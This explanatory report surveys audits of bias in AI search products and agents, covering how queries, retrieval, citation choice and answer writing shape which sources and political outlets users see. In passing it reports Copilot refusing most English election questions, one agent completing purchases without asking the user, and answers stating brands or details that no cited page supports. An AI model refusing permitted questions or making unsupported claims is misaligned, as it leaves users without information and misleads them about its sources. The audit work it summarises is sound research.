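# Bias in AI search and AI agents: what they put first, what they leave out, and what this means for free expression

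## What happens between a question and an AI answer?

AI search products such as ChatGPT, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini answer a question in prose, usually with a few links to web pages. A traditional search engine returns a ranked list of pages for the user to read, whereas an AI search product processes some pages itself and returns one text. AI agents also act on what they find, for instance by comparing several products and buying one. In both cases the user sees only the sources, products and political statements that get through the process. Bias here means that the process treats some sources, products or statements systematically worse than others. Washington (2025) objects in *Fragile Foundations* that a single answer implies a question has one definitive answer, whereas a page of search results leaves the disagreement visible.

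### One model under many products

Each of these products contains a foundation model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for any model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. For language models, most of the training consists of predicting missing or following words in an enormous body of text, so nobody has to label the data by hand. The resulting model is intentionally unfinished, and a company turns it into a product through further training or just by placing instructions before the user's question.

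Many companies share a few models because training one is expensive. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that it takes so many resources that the expense pays off only over many uses. Most product makers therefore pay to use another company's model. They send the user's question, along with their own instructions, to the model's developer or a cloud company, and display what comes back. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models with web search this way, and Google Cloud offers Claude, which is made by Google's rival Anthropic. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

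Bommasani and colleagues warned that every product adapted from a foundation model inherits that model's defects. This is a good reason to look for shared bias, but products also differ in what surrounds the model. For example, in a joint statement with Apple, Google (2026) announced that Apple's next models, including those behind its assistant Siri, would build on Gemini. Five months later, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that Siri does not use Google Search as its knowledge base, as Luis A. (2026) reported in *Apple quiere dejarlo claro*. Siri and Gemini users may therefore get answers from closely related models that have processed different pages. The two products could share a bias that comes from training without sharing one that comes from Google's search index.

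### From the question to the citations

In its guide for website owners, Google uses the example of how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The same example can illustrate the steps between a question and an AI answer.

The model first produces either an answer or a search request for the surrounding software to carry out. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a manual for companies that build on Claude, lists what normally triggers a search: recent events, prices, and details about organisations that may have changed. Claude answers questions about established facts from its training. It might or might not search when asked about weeds in a lawn. The product maker can use the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything, to change when Claude searches. If the model doesn't search, a page published after its training cannot contribute to the answer.

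If there is a search, the model writes the queries. Google calls this query fan-out. For a question about a weedy lawn, Google's example queries cover the best weedkillers, removing weeds without chemicals, and preventing them from growing. If the model wrote only weedkiller queries, the search would return a different set of pages.

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) recorded the search queries that the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini wrote for 651 questions about American home internet. ChatGPT wrote about four queries per question and kept 43% of the question's words. In 28% of its queries, it added a brand that the user had not named. These additions followed the model's training. ChatGPT wrote a brand into its queries in 67% of cases when the model also recommended that brand with search switched off, and in 11% of cases when it did not. In *Understanding ChatGPT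 Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) captured the internal traces of ChatGPT's website for 80 questions, half of them in Chinese. With GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT searched only in English in 67% to 70% of the runs on Chinese questions.

In the next step, retrieval, a search service compares the queries with an index (a stored collection of pages that crawlers have gathered) and returns a list of pages. Google's AI features use the index of its ordinary search engine, and a page qualifies only if it could appear in ordinary search results with a snippet of text. A page must be on the retrieved list to be cited. Chen and Koudas checked 22,315 links that ChatGPT cited, and all of them were on the list that its own search had returned.

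The model then selects pages from that list. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages at the top of the list but only 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. Order alone explains some of this difference. When Chen and Koudas showed the model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source in 60% of answers if the source came first and in 43% if it came last. Gemini's model showed no such difference. Other software may also remove some of the material before the model processes it. Claude can write code that filters the search results, and according to OpenAI's manual *Web search*, makers of products that use GPT models can restrict a search to up to 100 domains or block up to 100.

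The model then writes the answer and attaches citations. The answer can include information that the cited pages don't, because the model also draws on its training. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question had not named, no cited page named it either. A link can also fail to support the sentence it is attached to, a problem that *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) notes in earlier research.

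The figures may not apply to consumer apps, since Chen and Koudas tested small, cheap models (GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) on commercial questions. On ChatGPT's own website, Jiang and colleagues counted only 1.06 queries per answer for GPT-5.3 Instant and 1.45 for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI also now points product makers to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The sequence of steps is better supported than the figures, since all three companies' manuals describe much the same one.

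### How an agent ends with a purchase

*Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) describes how an agent repeats this sequence, writing queries, processing the results and searching again until it has what the task requires. Jiang and colleagues observed this pattern in GPT-5.4 Thinking, a ChatGPT model that works through a problem before it answers. It issued nearly 12 queries per run over about three rounds. The later rounds were narrower, with the share of queries confined to a particular website rising from 25% in the first round to 55% afterwards. Early results can therefore steer the rest of the search, and the agent may never find a seller that is missing from the first round.

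If the lawn owner has asked a browser agent to buy a weedkiller, the agent then opens shop pages, clicks, types and fills a basket. Whether it stops before paying depends on the agent. Staufer and colleagues report that ChatGPT Agent requires the user's approval for checkout, while Perplexity's browser Comet proceeds without asking for it once the user has started it. Google expects new standards such as the Universal Commerce Protocol to let search agents do more.

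An approval step guards against unwanted payments, but it comes after the agent has compared the products. The user approves or rejects one bottle and may never learn which others the agent considered, whereas someone who distrusts a chatbot's answer can at least open the links.

### Where bias can enter

There are eight points of entry, and no single company controls all of them.

The model's developer is responsible for the training data and later tuning. Training favours information that appears often in the data. Washington gives the example of a researcher who asks about unemployment law and gets the old version because it appears more often than the current one. In tuning, the developer trains the model further, often on people's ratings of its answers, to make some kinds of answer more likely.

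The product maker usually sets the system prompt and the filters. *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) describes how, in July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation one day and low birth rates the next, after xAI had changed the system prompt. A filter is separate software that checks the question or the answer and can return a standard refusal instead. Before the European elections of 2024, Copilot refused 90% of election questions in English but only 28% in German. The code of Copilot's web page marked these refusals differently from ordinary answers, which suggests that a filter, not the model, produced them.

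Responsibility is mixed for the remaining stages, which are the search index, retrieval, selection and writing. The search provider decides what the index contains and how to rank it. The model writes the queries, so its training also affects retrieval, and it then selects what to use and writes the answer. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that bias from retrieval deepens as the model writes. An audit that records only finished answers measures the combined effect of all the stages, and further experiments are needed to separate the model's bias from the index's.

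### Four kinds of omission

Material can be missing from an answer for four reasons, which call for different remedies. For example, a publisher can unblock a crawler, but that won't help if the crawler already has the page.

| Omission | What happened | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Not collected | The page never entered the training data or the search index | Very little; it looks the same as a failure of retrieval |
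| Not retrieved | The index holds the page, but the queries, the ranking or a blocked domain kept it off the list | The page's absence from the list of sources, where the product reveals one |
| Retrieved but unused | The model received the page and took nothing from it | Only a partial trace: the page is on the list but has no citation |
| Refused | The model or a filter declined or dodged the request | Usually the refusal itself |

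A missing citation is only partial evidence that a page went unused, because the page may still have influenced the answer. For this reason, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) treats retrieval, citation and use in the answer as separate stages. Refusals are the easiest omission to count, which helps explain why audits of political requests concentrate on them. Ordinary users have almost no way of noticing the other three kinds of omission.

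### Biased compared with what?

An answer that cites three pages out of 26 has to leave out most of them to be useful, so an omission alone doesn't show bias. A lopsided result doesn't prove much on its own either. In the home-internet questions, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to internet providers' websites, compared with 17% of Gemini's. This difference could mean that ChatGPT is biased towards companies or that Gemini is biased against them. A claim of bias needs a baseline, a statement of what equal treatment would have looked like. Four baselines are relevant to AI search and agents.

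- Ordinary search results. The researcher puts the same question to a conventional search engine and compares the sources, as *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) does with Google Search, Gemini and AI Overviews. This baseline detects a change from what people used to see. It does not establish that the change is for the worse, since a conventional ranking is itself the outcome of algorithms and moderation.
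- Identical content under different source names. Everything stays fixed except the name. Chen and Koudas gave ChatGPT's model product profiles and told it that the brand names were random and carried no information. The same profile reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and in 39% under another. Of the four baselines this one isolates a cause best, though at the price of an artificial setting. Outside the laboratory a name can be real evidence of quality.
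- The same request about different countries. A researcher might ask for a satirical poem about one head of government and then about another, and compare how often the model refuses. The difficulty is that countries differ in fact, so some differences in the answers may be accurate.
- The standards of human rights law. Here the comparison is with a norm, not with another output: would the omission count as a restriction of free expression, and if so, would the law permit it?

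Repetition matters for the first three. Jiang and colleagues ran each question 20 times, and about 41% of the web addresses that GPT-5.3 Instant considered appeared in only one run. A single answer may leave out a newspaper by chance, but it is a finding if most answers leave it out when the baseline includes it.

### How small differences add up

In this invented example, two groups of publishers, A and B, each start with 1,000 relevant pages. At each of four stages, B's pages pass 80% as often as A's.

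| After this stage | B's pages for every page of A | B's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 50% |
| Collection | 0.80 | 44% |
| Retrieval | 0.64 | 39% |
| Selection | 0.51 | 34% |
| Citation in the answer | 0.41 | 29% |

The last row comes from raising 0.8 to the fourth power, which gives 0.41, and dividing that by the two groups' total of 1.41, which gives 0.29. An auditor who examined only one stage would find a fairly mild disadvantage, enough to lower B's share from 50% to 44%, but the reader of the answer sees the combined effect of all four. If an agent put the surviving pages through the same four stages again, B's share would drop to about 14%.

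The calculation assumes that every stage is biased in the same direction and by the same amount, which may not be true of real products. Chen and Koudas found that, among pages ChatGPT had retrieved at equal rank, threads from the forum Reddit had 0.3 times the odds of being cited, while brands' own pages had 1.7 times the odds. A group's share can therefore fall at one stage and recover at the next, or nearly disappear at a single stage.

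## Which sources do AI search products cite?

Three large audits from 2025 found that many of the pages AI search products cite would not appear on the first page of an ordinary search for the same question.

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary search with five AI systems from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity, using 4,706 English queries in September 2025. The queries included real Bing searches, questions people had asked ChatGPT, and questions about politics, science and shopping. AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its ordinary results, took 53% of their websites from outside the top ten ordinary results and 27% from outside the top 100. Their sources also changed faster. Between two rounds about two months apart, the links in ordinary search overlapped by 45% and those in AI Overviews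 by 18%.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared Google and Bing with ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode on 55,936 queries, most of them built from topics that were trending in the United States in July and August 2025. Of the websites that came up, 38% appeared in both kinds of search, 37% only in the AI products, and the remaining quarter only in Google or Bing. The 37% probably overstates the difference, because six products will turn up more websites than two. Comparing one AI product with one search engine on the same query avoids this problem, and the average overlap was still below 40% for every pair.

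For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, researchers sent 11,500 queries to Google's ordinary search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7 and 8 December 2025. They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of different pages across both. It runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary search, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary search, and 0.11 between Gemini and AI Overviews. For lists of about nine pages each, 0.18 means roughly three shared pages and 0.11 means two. Google builds AI Overviews on a lightweight Gemini model, so products that use the same model family can evidently still cite different sources.

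Chance explains some of the gap, but not most of it. When the researchers ran the same query twice on the same system, the similarity between the two runs was 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

Somebody who switched from Google to Bing would see a bigger change in sources than somebody who switched to Google's AI. On a measure of similarity that gives more weight to the top of the list, Google's ordinary results scored 0.23 against AI Overviews and 0.21 against Gemini, but 0.14 against Bing's ordinary results (the Bing figure comes from 100 queries). However, few people ever switched to Bing, while AI Overviews appeared for 51.5% of a sample of real users' queries without anyone having to choose them.

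The AI products also cite less popular websites than ordinary Google search does. In ordinary search, the top result came from one of the 1,000 most visited websites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for AI Overviews and 32.6% for Gemini. Gemini's figure is lower partly because some large publishers block Google's AI crawler. Both AI products cited government and educational sites less often than ordinary search did, and cited Google's own sites, especially YouTube, more often. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the websites ChatGPT cited were about as popular as those in Google's search results.

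### More variety overall, fewer sources in each answer

Zhang and colleagues report that the AI products spread their citations more evenly across websites than Google and Bing did, but gave fewer links. An average AI answer contained 4.3 links, compared with 10.3 on a page of ordinary search results. Grok gave no links in 82% of its answers, and Gemini gave none in 38%.

An AI search product can cite a wider range of websites overall than an ordinary search engine while showing each person fewer. Suppose that ten people each ask a different question. The search engine gives each person ten links, seven to the same big websites (Wikipedia, YouTube and so on) and three to specialist sites that differ for each question. Together, the ten people see 37 websites. The AI product gives each person only four links, but all go to specialist sites that differ for each question, so together they see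 40. The overall range matters to small publishers who hope to be found, while the number of sources in each answer matters more to a reader who wants to compare accounts of one question.

An answer with fewer sources does not necessarily cover less. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to list the concepts that came up for each query, and counted how many each system mentioned. Ordinary search covered 78% of the concepts and the AI systems between 71% and 78%. The first five ordinary results were usually enough for high coverage. Ordinary search did better than the AI systems when a query was vague or ambiguous, such as "what is an example of inequality?". On the 10% of queries where the systems agreed least, ordinary search covered 67% of the concepts, AI Overviews 55%, and a version of GPT-4o that decides whether to search 48%.

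News is different, because AI products can also draw on fewer sources overall. For *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025), Minici, Consonni and colleagues asked three models for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, from the Gaza war to sea-level rise, every day for a week in May 2025. Google News returned about 20 different outlets per topic, compared with 15 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 13 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11 for GPT-4o mini. Only Gemini's shortfall was small enough to be due to chance.

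Real users' questions produced similar results for OpenAI. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 24,069 conversations from a website where people put their own questions to two AI search models and choose the better answer. Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations in the OpenAI models' answers, and the Associated Press received 12.2%. The top 20 outlets received 67% of OpenAI's news citations, compared with 32% of Google's and 29% of Perplexity's.

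### Ranking pages by meaning

One reason an AI product might cite a page that ordinary search ranks below 100th place is that the model searches with its own queries. Another may be how retrieval systems rank pages.

The oldest search method counts matching words and gives extra weight to pages that many other sites link to. Newer systems also compare meanings. A small language model, the ranker, converts each page into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. In training, the ranker learns to give similar numbers to texts that people would treat as answers to the same question. It converts the query in the same way, and the system returns the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's. A search about killing dandelions can then return a page on "broadleaf weed control" that never mentions dandelions. Ordinary search engines use these methods too, along with links and many other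 signals, and companies do not publish the exact mix.

The usual measure of closeness treats the two lists of numbers as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This can favour short pages. In a simplified embedding with only two numbers, one for weeds and one for mowing, a query about weeds is (1, 0). A short page only about weeds is also (1, 0) and scores 1. A long guide to lawn care that covers both subjects equally is (1, 1) and scores 0.71, even if its advice on weeds is better. Engineers reduce the problem by cutting long pages into passages and scoring each separately. The calculation doesn't measure whether a page is accurate or who published it, so a system needs other signals to favour accurate pages.

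Rankers may also favour text written by AI. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* cites several experiments in which AI-based retrieval systems favoured AI-generated documents, and one in which they favoured politically biased content. The preference for AI-generated text may arise because rankers are themselves language models, which represent its typical phrasing well. However, those experiments used fixed collections of documents, and a product that searches the whole web applies other filters that could weaken or cancel the effect.

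The citations of real products give indirect evidence of how they choose sources. Zhang and colleagues compared 10,000 pages from AI search with 10,000 from conventional search and found that the AI products' pages were easier to read, with an average US school grade level of 14.6 compared with 18.2. They also trained a classifier to distinguish websites that only AI products cited from those that only Google or Bing returned. A site's popularity and its number of outgoing links were the most useful features. AI products favoured less visited sites that linked to many others. The classifier was poor at recognising the Google and Bing sites, so these differences only suggest how AI products choose sources.

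### Do the cited news outlets lean left?

Researchers who measure the political leaning of citations need a score for each outlet, which they commonly get in one of two ways. Some use ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an American organisation whose reviewers place outlets on a scale from left to right. Others, including Yang, use scores based on each outlet's audience. Yang's scores came from researchers who had matched more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts to American voter registrations. A website scores −1 if the people who share it are overwhelmingly Democrats and +1 if they are overwhelmingly Republicans. Yang counted websites below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning.

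Only 9% of the 366,087 citations in Yang's data went to news outlets. Of these news citations, left-leaning outlets received 26.3% in answers from Google's models, 23.6% in Perplexity's and 14.5% in OpenAI's. Right-leaning outlets received 0.8%, 1.2% and 0.3%. The rest went to centrist outlets, which on this scale include the *New York Times*, CNN and the *Guardian*. The imbalance remained after Yang controlled for the subject of the question, the user's country and the length of the answer. In 1,534 comparisons, the leaning of the cited outlets had no significant effect on which answer users preferred.

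Some of the left-leaning share has little to do with American politics. The scale labels outlets by the politics of the Americans who share them, so it classifies Spain's *El País*, France's *Le Monde* and the Russian business site RBC as left-leaning because mostly Democrats share them. These three outlets account for 3.9 percentage points of OpenAI's 14.5% left-leaning share. Without them, OpenAI would still cite left-leaning outlets far more than right-leaning ones.

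A more serious objection is that ordinary search also leans left. Zhang and colleagues scored the websites in their audit with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, and all eight systems, including Google and Bing, averaged left of center. Gemini had a noticeable group of outliers, with 6.4% of its rated citations going to far-left sites. Yang reviews earlier audits of Google that also found more left-leaning sources than right-leaning ones. One study in that review sent over 80,000 queries from 11 countries to Google News and to a search tool built on GPT-4o, and the AI tool leaned slightly less to the left than Google News.

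Minici and colleagues compared three AI models directly with Google News, again using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cited outlets further to the right than Google News did, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cited outlets slightly further to the left. Describing the user as left-wing or right-wing, rich or poor, old or young, male or female made no significant difference. The evidence therefore shows that right-leaning outlets get few citations from either AI search or ordinary search, but not that AI search as a whole is to the left of ordinary search. Whether the low number of citations is a bias depends on how many those outlets ought to get. Many of the most widely trusted American outlets count as left-leaning, so a system that simply favoured trusted outlets would produce a similar imbalance.

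A different rater would probably not have changed the results for political leaning much, since the audience scores agree well with those of Media Bias/Fact Check and of AllSides, another rating organisation. The results for reliability depend more on the rater. By Media Bias/Fact Check's scores, Claude's outlets were slightly less factual than those of Google News, and Gemini's were about the same. When Minici and colleagues instead used the list of reliable and unreliable sources that Wikipedia's editors maintain, all three models came out as more reliable than Google News. The choice of rater also matters in the audit by Zhang and colleagues, because Wikipedia made up nearly a third of the rated citations and Media Bias/Fact Check gives it a middling score for credibility. Gemini cited Wikipedia more than the others did and came last for credibility, so its position depends heavily on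 that score.

The direction of the bias can reverse when researchers count something other than outlets. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) counted the parties and politicians that came up in response to neutral questions before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. In five countries, the radical right's share of mentions in Google's results was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls and 17 points above its share of media coverage. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than its share in the polls, though not more than the media did, and gave extra attention to the Greens.

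These results are compatible with a left-leaning choice of outlets, because a left-leaning newspaper that attacks a radical-right party still mentions it, and the study did not measure whether mentions were friendly or hostile. The study also has much more data on search engines than on AI, with 4,358 pages of search results but only 205 AI answers. The ChatGPT answers came from a version without web access, so they reflect the model's training and don't show which sources it would have cited.

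### Five models and the 2026 Senate races

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five leading AI models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races every day from 17 October to 3 November. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model, race and day. The question left it to each model whether to tell voters about the candidates, the polls or how to vote. The researchers then traced what each model searched for, found and cited.

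The models already differed in the search queries they wrote, and each cited one news outlet more than any other.

| Model | What it searched for | Most-cited news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Mostly the candidates' positions, hardly ever polls | Associated Press |
| Claude | Polls in 30% of answers, the candidates' positions in 6% | Yahoo |
| Gemini | Mostly the candidates' positions, hardly ever polls | PBS |
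| Grok | The candidates, the issues and how to vote | *New York Times* |

The models differed just as much in what they cited. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mainly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either. Over half of its citations were to news, and it also relied on Wikipedia and polls. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any website that averages polls.

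Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. A voter who asked GPT would mostly get official information and the candidates' own claims, while one who asked Claude would get journalists' accounts and the state of the race. Neither selection is obviously right. Campaign sites are the best evidence of what candidates promise but poor evidence of whether the promises are realistic, and news reports often focus on who is winning.

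Models overlap little in the sources they cite, so it is hard to speak of a single AI bias in the choice of sources. Models from the same company cite much more similar sources. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of news citations in Yang's data ranged from 0.82 to 0.99 for models from the same company and from 0.11 to 0.58 for models from different companies. Preferences can also last. OpenAI's models favoured Reuters and the Associated Press in the spring of 2025, and GPT still cited the Associated Press more than any other news outlet in the autumn of 2026, several model generations later.

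Commercial agreements may be one cause. Minici and colleagues listed 68 outlets with publicly documented OpenAI partnerships and found that GPT-4o mini ranked them higher, and gave them a larger share of its results, than the other systems did. Because the other systems ranked the same outlets lower, better or more relevant articles are a less likely explanation. The comparison cannot show whether OpenAI favours its partners deliberately or just has easier access to their pages.

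Two other tests suggest that voters who use AI may miss official sources or not be told that a source is partisan. *AI and Elections*, a report by the American pro-democracy organisation States United, describes two rounds of testing in late 2025 and early 2026. The AI platforms became more accurate between the rounds but did not consistently direct voters to their state's official election website. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, examined 168 election answers from seven chatbots in 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that imitates a local newspaper, and only one identified such a site as partisan.

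NewsGuard and Yang measured different things, so NewsGuard's figure looks alarming next to Yang's finding that about 90% or more of news citations went to high-quality outlets. NewsGuard counted an answer if at least one of its links led to a partisan site, whereas Yang counted individual citations, mostly in answers to nonpolitical questions. Models may also do worse on local races, where there are fewer genuine reports to cite.

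### AI-written pages among the sources

Some of the pages that AI products cite were written by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked the public websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 of them, and Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified about 16% of those as AI-generated.

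The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Copilot's lead is large enough to take seriously. ChatGPT's last place is less certain, because 7.3% matches its share when calculated from all the pages it cited, including those whose text the researchers could not extract.

The 16% figure depends on how accurately Pangram detects AI-written text. In the researchers' own tests, it correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts. Its false alarm rate is therefore probably below 1.5%, which would account for fewer than 300 of the 3,056 pages it flagged. However, the human texts all dated from before 2022 and came from only four genres, so the rate could be higher on today's web pages, where people often use AI to polish their own writing. In a harder test, Pangram missed 31% of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified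 as publishing AI-written material. If all those articles were AI-written and Pangram missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%, so Allaham and Diakopoulos treat 16% as a lower bound.

Most of the flagged pages came from obscure websites. The 25 most cited websites received 23.8% of all citations but contained only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages, while 59% of the websites in the audit received just one citation. The variety described above therefore has a drawback, because a product that cites thousands of little-known sites has more trouble checking them. Pangram also flagged pages on well-known sites, including Reddit, the *Times of India* and PubMed Central, the American government's archive of scientific articles.

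The audit did not check whether the AI-written pages were accurate. It also did not compare the citations with ordinary search results. If 16% of Google's results for the same questions were also AI-generated, the AI products would only be reflecting what is on the web. The finding shows that AI products cite a lot of AI-written text, but not that they prefer it. An error that one model makes can still become a source for another, and the reader will see a citation that looks independent. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged pages by hand and found no disclosure of AI authorship on any of them.

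### Chinese-language products

Nearly all of this evidence concerns questions in English. The largest set of Chinese-language data covers four mainstream platforms, each tested on the web and in its app. Researchers ran 614 queries three times on each of the eight versions and collected 160,860 usable citation records, about 11 per answer.

Two of the best predictors of whether the platforms would use a page were how well its content fitted the question and how many other sources mentioned the same thing. A commercial score for the website's overall quality was not the best predictor of any outcome. One would expect these results if the platforms ranked pages mainly by meaning, but the data cannot confirm that they do.

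The platforms cited recent pages much more often than older ones. For questions that needed current information, the number of cited pages halved with every 39 days of age. For other questions it halved every 68 days, so pages from six months earlier received about a sixth as many citations as new ones. Under such a system, correct information on an older page is at a serious disadvantage unless newer pages repeat it.

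Only 8.3% of the brands on the cited pages appeared in the answers, and about 13% of the brand mentions in the answers had no match among the citations. About 71% of the contact details in the answers were missing from the page text that the researchers had collected. The model may have invented some of these details, or taken them from its training or from parts of a page that the researchers' crawler did not capture.

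Western products raise a different problem for Chinese speakers. Yang describes an audit that asked Copilot the same questions in five languages before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. Whatever the language, Copilot relied heavily on English-language sources from Britain and the United States. A Taiwanese voter who asked about the election in Chinese could therefore get an answer in Chinese based mainly on what foreign journalists wrote for foreign readers.

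The Chinese platforms also cited different sources in their apps than on their websites for the same question. Most of the audits in this section used websites or developer APIs, so their figures may not hold for people who search in phone apps.

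## What gets lost between the sources and the answer?

A link under an AI answer shows which page the product cited, but not how much of that page the answer includes. The model may repeat the page's main argument, take a single date from it, or state its tentative conclusion as fact. Few readers open the links, so most know the source only through the answer.

### Matching answers to the cited pages

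*Answer Bubbles*, a study by University of Illinois researchers, compared five systems on 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. The systems were GPT-4o mini without web search, the same model with web search, Google's AI Overviews, Google's ordinary search, and Perplexity's search combined with a Grok model. The questions date from around 2018, so few of them concern current news.

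The researchers listed the 100 websites that each system cited most. AI Overviews and ordinary Google search had 68% of these sites in common, but GPT with search shared 24% with AI Overviews and 25% with ordinary search. Social media and forums received 0.1% of GPT's citations, 8.5% of those in AI Overviews and 13.4% of the links in ordinary search. All the systems cited Wikipedia more than any other site.

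To measure what the answers took from these pages, the researchers sampled 1,100 questions per system. They had GPT-4o mini split each answer into single factual claims, about 16 per answer. For example, "Dandelions are perennials that spread by seed" would become one claim about lifespan and one about seeds. They then downloaded the cited pages and cut them into overlapping passages of about 100 words. A second language model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, estimated the probability that each passage supported each claim. A page's score for a claim is the highest probability among its passages, and its coverage is the average of those scores over all the answer's claims. A coverage of 0.5 roughly means that the page supports half of the answer's claims.

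Coverage is therefore only an indirect measure of what gets lost. A page can have high coverage even if the answer leaves out most of its content, as long as the few things in the answer also appear on the page. If two pages contain the same fact, it counts toward the coverage of both, whichever one the model used.

### Which pages count for less

The Equal Coverage measure describes how evenly an answer reflects the pages it cites. It is the average distance between each page's coverage and the mean coverage for that answer. If an answer cites three pages with coverage of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the mean is 0.5, the distances are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, and the measure is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/3 ≈ 0.13. A value of 0 means perfectly even coverage, which isn't always good. Three pages with coverage of 0.1 each would give 0, although the answer has little to do with any of them.

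The average score, where higher means less even, was 0.164 for GPT with search, 0.177 for Google's AI Overviews and 0.178 for Perplexity. AI Overviews appeared for only 58% of the questions, so its average covers a different set of questions from GPT's. On the 338 questions where both systems had a usable score, the averages were 0.159 and 0.166, and chance could easily explain the difference.

The level of coverage did still differ on those 338 questions, at 0.50 for GPT and 0.44 for AI Overviews. The researchers conclude that Google cites more pages but uses each one less thoroughly. Google's lower score could also mean that it combines more varied information, since an answer that draws different facts from many sources tends to have lower coverage than one that repeats what its sources agree on. For example, if five pages each contribute different facts in equal amounts, each has a coverage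 of only 0.2, whereas three pages that all say the same thing can each come close to 1.

A second measure, Coverage Parity, tests whether some kinds of page get less coverage than others across many answers. The researchers calculated how far each page's coverage was above or below the mean for the pages cited in the same answer, then averaged these gaps for each kind of page. Coverage Parity is the average size of these average gaps within a grouping, such as short, medium and long pages, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. The average gaps themselves, given here in percentage points, are more informative because they show which kinds of page get less coverage.

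| Kind of page | GPT with search | AI Overviews | Perplexity with Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 | +9.6 |
| Government | −4.2 | −3.5 | −4.6 |
| Social media and forums | Too few to measure | −22.1 | Too few to measure |
| Negative in tone | −3.7 (could be chance) | −13.8 | −10.1 |
| Under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 | −14.4 |
| Over 800 words | +3.9 | +4.6 | +5.0 |

The largest gap in the table is for forums in AI Overviews, and it is based mostly on 149 Reddit pages. The average page in an AI Overview had a coverage of about 45%, so a forum page 22 points below that supports less than a quarter of the answer's claims. GPT hardly ever cites forums. Google does link to them, but they support relatively little of its answers. The systems cite Wikipedia most, and their answers also match it more closely than they match other pages.

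The effect of page length depends largely on how the researchers combined the scores of a page's passages. They counted only the best passage, so a page with more passages had more chances of a high score. When they averaged over all passages instead, in a smaller sample, the disadvantage of short pages in AI Overviews shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1, and in the other two systems it became a slight advantage. But averaging favors short pages, because most passages on a long page have nothing to do with any given claim, so the true effect may lie in between. The scoring method may also explain part of the gaps for forum posts, which are often short, and Wikipedia articles, which are often long.

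The researchers add that low coverage does not show that a page deserved more. If an answer cites a Reddit thread for one person's experience with a weedkiller, the thread may support only one claim out of 16, and that could be the right use of it. The gap for negative pages is more worrying if it means shoppers see less of the critical reviews, but low coverage could mean either that the answer neglected a warning or that it left out a complaint other pages had already covered.

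### Fewer hedging words

AI answers based on a web search contain fewer hedging words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps". In *Answer Bubbles*, these made up 2.5% of the words when GPT-4o mini answered without search, 1.5% when it searched, and 1.0% in AI Overviews. Perplexity's share was 2.2%, so the effect varies a lot between products. Words of certainty, such as "always" and "never", fell by a smaller proportion, so their number per 100 hedging words rose from 39 without search to 49 in both GPT with search and AI Overviews.

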